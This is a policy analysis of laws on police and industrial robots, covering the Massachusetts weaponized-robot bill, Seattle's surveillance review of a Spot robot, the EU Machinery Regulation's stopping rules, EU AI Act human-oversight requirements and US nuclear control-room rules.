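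There is little evidence of how often police would use robots to kill if they were allowed to. Dallas was still the only case in the United States when Common Dreams (2022) published a civil-liberties argument against arming police robots. Few departments had a policy that allowed this use, so the single case may not reflect restraint, and the number could rise if cities gave explicit permission.

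Critics also worry that a robot carrying a live explosive charge could lose its radio link near a suspect and any hostages, which would be more serious than losing it beside a suspicious package. Robots usually respond to a lost link by stopping and cutting power, which would leave the charge there with nobody able to retrieve it safely.

Police can reduce this risk with a cable or a second detonator, like the backup in Dallas. But a backup helps only when officers still want the charge to explode. If a hostage walks into the room just after the operator presses the button, a delayed command could kill the hostage.

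San Francisco's policy specified who could order an explosion, but controlling a remote weapon requires more than that. Requiring a senior officer's approval would not prevent a delayed command from setting off the explosive after the approval was out of date. The command should expire after a short time, and firing should require two separate messages, as the Pentagon's safety guide recommends.

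### The Massachusetts bill and other state laws

Massachusetts has the most advanced state bill on armed robots, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The bill, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), avoids the problem with California's wording because its definition of "robotic device" covers any machine that moves at a distance from the person in charge of it, whether it follows commands, reacts to its own sensors or does both. A joystick-driven robot, a K5 and a Spot on a recorded route would all count.

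The bill would make it a crime, punishable by at least 18 months in prison, to manufacture, sell, possess or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. It would also ban using any robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

The law does not require a human operator, because its sponsors chose to restrict certain acts rather than the method of control. An unarmed police robot could legally patrol by itself, while an armed one would generally be illegal even if an officer were controlling it.

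The bill's exceptions would let police use an armed robot to destroy or defuse explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reported the second exception as covering "imminent threats" in general, but the bill's wording is narrower. That exception would cover using a robot to blow open a door to reach a hostage, but not to kill a gunman as Dallas police did.

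Neither exception would clearly allow an officer to restrain somebody with a robot. In 2024, Texas police pinned down an armed man with a bomb-squad robot. On a plain reading of the bill, Massachusetts officers who did the same would commit a crime. It is less clear whether the bill would prohibit cornering a man with a robot, as Massachusetts police did with Spot that year.

The bill also appears to have a drafting mistake. It lets police test and train with armed robots only for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)". Clause (ii) is the destruction of property, and clause (iii) is the training exception itself. Bomb disposal is in clause (i), so a strict reader could conclude that a bomb squad may fire a disruptor at a real bomb but may not train with the disruptor.

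Lawmakers narrowed the bill's oversight rules before the vote. An earlier draft, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025), would have required police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property that an officer would need a warrant to enter. It would also have required them to report every use of a robot. The later version limits both duties to robots that carry a weapon or a disruptor. The Constitution may still require a warrant for an unarmed robot, but the bill would not require police to report its use.

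Even for armed robots, the reports would cover only the date and time, the target and purpose, the permitted reason, whether the robot carried a weapon and whether police had a warrant. Police would not have to report the operator's name, a lost link or an uncommanded movement, so the state could not use the reports to count how often the robots failed.

The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee the next day. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no action after that, and the formal session ended on 31 July. The legislature can still pass uncontested bills in informal sessions, where a single member's objection can block a bill.

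California came closer to a ban in 2024, when both chambers of its legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, a bill on armed robots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because, Mintz reports, it would have ruled out some beneficial police uses. In 2025 North Dakota extended its stalking and harassment laws to people who use robots. No state appears to have passed a law in 2025 or 2026 that requires a person to control a police robot's movements.

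### Manufacturers' bans on weapons

In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other robotics companies signed an open letter pledging not to arm their robots. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm Spot and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does, according to Common Dreams.

The companies also want legal support. Wessling (2025) reports in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* that a lawyer for Boston Dynamics testified for the Senate's version of the bill alongside two industry groups. The ACLU of Massachusetts also supported the original proposal. Boston Dynamics has a commercial reason to support the bill, since a shooting by one customer's robot could scare off many other customers. This interest gives the company more reason to enforce the ban and doesn't make the ban less useful.

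A manufacturer's ban on weapons, such as the one in Boston Dynamics' licence, binds only its own customers. Another American company, Ghost Robotics, has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military market. The robot Dallas police used came from Remotec, which sold a shotgun mount. A city that wants to keep weapons off all its robots therefore needs its own rule, as New York has.

### Seattle's additional Spot

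Seattle officials had to decide whether an existing approval for remotely operated vehicles also covered the robot Spot. The city's surveillance ordinance requires the council to approve an impact report before a department acquires surveillance technology. When the city has already approved similar technology, a new purchase needs another review only if it is a "material change", which includes new capabilities or uses that the original report left out.

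In the spring of 2026, the Seattle police bomb squad asked for an additional Spot robot from the supplier RADeCO. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) describes Spot as a "remotely operated robotic system" that lets trained operators inspect and handle dangerous devices from a distance. Officials placed the additional robot under the police department's existing approval and found no material change.

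The older approval was for machines that officers drive by remote control into dangerous places. Spot does the same jobs, but it has abilities that an ordinary tracked robot doesn't need or usually have:

| Task | Typical tracked robot | Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | The operator adjusts the flippers and keeps the robot balanced | Software places the feet and centres the robot |
| Opening a door | The operator moves the arm step by step | One command can open the door and take the robot through |
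| Recovering from a fall | Depends on the model and the operator's skill | Software works out how to stand up |
| Repeating a route | The operator drives it again | The robot can follow a recording |

Seattle officials did not publish a comparison like this, so residents can't tell whether the officials considered it. The bomb squad may never use recorded routes, but the definition of a material change includes new capabilities as well as new uses. A robot that can walk a route by itself has a capability that people wouldn't expect from the words "remotely operated."

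The decision is easier to defend as a judgement about privacy. Spot was subject to review because it collects data that could identify people, and its cameras probably record much the same things as an older robot's. Having software choose its footsteps makes little difference to what they record. An official could therefore correctly find no change in surveillance even if nobody in the city had examined the change in how the robot moves.

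In the same report, officials decided that the Seattle Fire Department's proposed drones needed a new impact report because of their possible effects on civil liberties, even though the drones also have a human operator. Of the 104 technologies and projects covered, only the drones needed one.

The ordinance is harder to apply to software updates. If Boston Dynamics added a new way of detecting people to a robot that Seattle already owned, the bomb squad could gain a capability without buying anything. The city's definition is broad enough to cover such an update, but someone would have to tell the privacy office about it.

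### Europe's rules for machines

European Union law first regulates how manufacturers design the machines used at industrial sites. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It places duties on manufacturers and others who sell machines, such as importers, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

The regulation does not cover machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", so a bomb-disposal robot built for police is probably exempt. Spot probably isn't, because Boston Dynamics designed it as a general-purpose robot and sells most units to industry.

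Some nuclear equipment is exempt too, but only if complying with the regulation could undermine the site's nuclear safety. For example, a rule that made a robot halt immediately might undermine safety if the robot was holding a valve open. Most inspection robots at nuclear sites would be unlikely to qualify.

For remote-controlled machines, the most important rule is about stopping. The machine has to stop "automatically and immediately", and must not operate dangerously, in any of four situations:

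- The driver loses control.
- The machine receives a stop signal.
- It detects a fault in a part that matters for safety.
- It receives no "validation signal" within a specified time.

The 2006 directive already contains the same four conditions, so manufacturers have had many years to meet them. The last condition makes a keep-alive signal a legal requirement. The regulation lets the manufacturer set the time limit, but a long limit would defeat the signal's purpose. Spot can walk several metres even during its standard three-second wait.

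On a staircase, the requirement to stop conflicts with the regulation's requirements that a failed connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation" and that nothing the machine is holding should fall. Spot may fall if it stops there immediately, but walking down first would delay the required stop.

After the signal fails, AutoReturn can take Spot tens of metres back along its path. During that walk, Spot behaves more like an autonomous machine than a remote-controlled one, and should have to meet the rules for autonomous machines. A manufacturer could argue that walking off the stairs is the last part of a safe stop, which is reasonable for a few steps but a poor defence of AutoReturn.

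The European Union's rules don't require anyone to steer autonomous mobile machinery, which they define as a mobile machine with a mode in which it handles its own essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". Depending on the risks, the machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both.

Where relevant, the machine also needs a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use it only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and only when able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. If the function isn't active, the machine must not operate.

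The regulation requires a human supervisor, but the supervisor does not approve each action. It describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor may look away while the machine works. The machine's control system must provide the safety functions even when the supervisor gives an order. This division makes sense because remote operation involves delays, and a person who needs a second to react can't be the main protection for someone standing a metre from the machine.

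The regulation generally allows a stopped machine to restart only when someone deliberately uses a control. In automatic mode, the machine may restart by itself if this creates no danger. Spot can start walking again when someone moves a chair out of its way, so a manufacturer would have to show that this is safe for the person who moved the chair.

The design rules also cover controls and sales literature. A stick or button that can cause dangerous movement has to return to neutral when the driver lets go, unless the control has pre-set positions. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Sales literature can't contradict the manual on safety. For example, a seller can't advertise a robot as safe to walk beside if its manual sets a minimum distance of two metres.

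A machine that works with some autonomy and whose behaviour can keep evolving must also be able to record how its safety software made decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Spot's walking network learned in simulation before its release, so it may fall outside this rule. The regulation allows the data to be used only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so an injured person could not demand it under this rule.

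### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on what the software is for. Under Article 14, developers have to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

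Being able to override a system is different from having to approve what it does. If software marked a valve as closed and an engineer had a button to reject the mark, the design could satisfy Article 14 even if the engineer never pressed the button.

Article 14 is stricter about software that remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if legislators consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove the second check in some of the cases where a wrong match would do the most harm.

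Most of a police robot's software probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk police uses include judging the reliability of evidence and some kinds of crime prediction. They don't include balancing on stairs, and labeling guns in live video doesn't clearly fit any of them. The Act would therefore do little about a false "gun" label on an operator's screen unless the software also did something on the high-risk list.

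The rules for most high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For a robot at a chemical plant, the Machinery Regulation applies sooner.

### What nuclear regulators require

US reactor rules require a human operator much more directly. At a conventional nuclear power plant, only a licensed operator may handle the controls that directly change the reactor's power. A licensed operator at the controls must also know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could affect the power.

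The rule requires a reactor operator's consent only for actions that could change the reactor's power. A robot can photograph a pipe or measure radiation without consent, but it would need consent to turn a valve that could change the power, whether a technician was steering it or it was following a program.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of use. At the first two, software informs a human decision. At the third, the software decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. The commission expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny, but the plan does not ban any of them.

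In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint advice on AI in nuclear work. They advise developers to consider how much the AI does without a person, how serious a failure would be, and human factors such as whether a person can realistically supervise the system. The advice isn't binding, and it doesn't require a human in the loop for every use of AI.

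British law can even favour automation, because it requires nuclear sites to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If an automatic cable winder tangles less often than one that a tired operator controls, that duty is a reason to install the automatic one. A site would have to show that the operator makes the work safer.

### Rules about purposes and rules about design

Police rules mostly cover who approves a robot and what officers may use it for. Machine rules mostly cover how it has to behave. The human role differs as much as the subject:

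| Rule | What it controls | What a person has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 481 | Police acquisition and use | Elected officials approve a policy | In force |
| US small-drone rules | Outdoor flights | A pilot must be able to direct the drone | In force |
| Massachusetts bill | Weapons, threats and restraint | Nothing specific to control | House approval only |
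| EU Machinery Regulation | Design of the machine | Drive it, or supervise it if it is autonomous | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk software | Be able to oversee and stop it | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| US reactor rules | Reactor controls | A licensed operator performs the action | In force |

Only the reactor rule puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, because it names an action that can't lawfully go ahead without a qualified person. It works because regulators could specify exactly which controls it covers. A similar police rule could name firing a disruptor or opening an occupied room, which would be much easier to enforce than a general promise that an officer operates the robot.

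The two kinds of rule also leave different gaps. A California council could approve a robot for hostage calls without learning that it has an 18-hour check-in limit. The European Machinery Regulation does not address whether police should send a robot to a homeless camp, however reliably the robot stops when its signal fails.

In Europe, the Machinery Regulation exempts purpose-built police robots, and national police rules may not cover their design. The United States has no close equivalent of the regulation for ground robots. Portland could announce that an officer operates its Spot robot by remote control without having to meet any legal definition of the term.

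American departments could get some of the same protection without a new law by writing the four European stopping conditions into their purchase contracts. The contracts could also set a maximum time for each condition and require the seller to demonstrate all four on a staircase. Boston Dynamics already sells Spot in Europe, so it should be able to explain how the robot meets the conditions.
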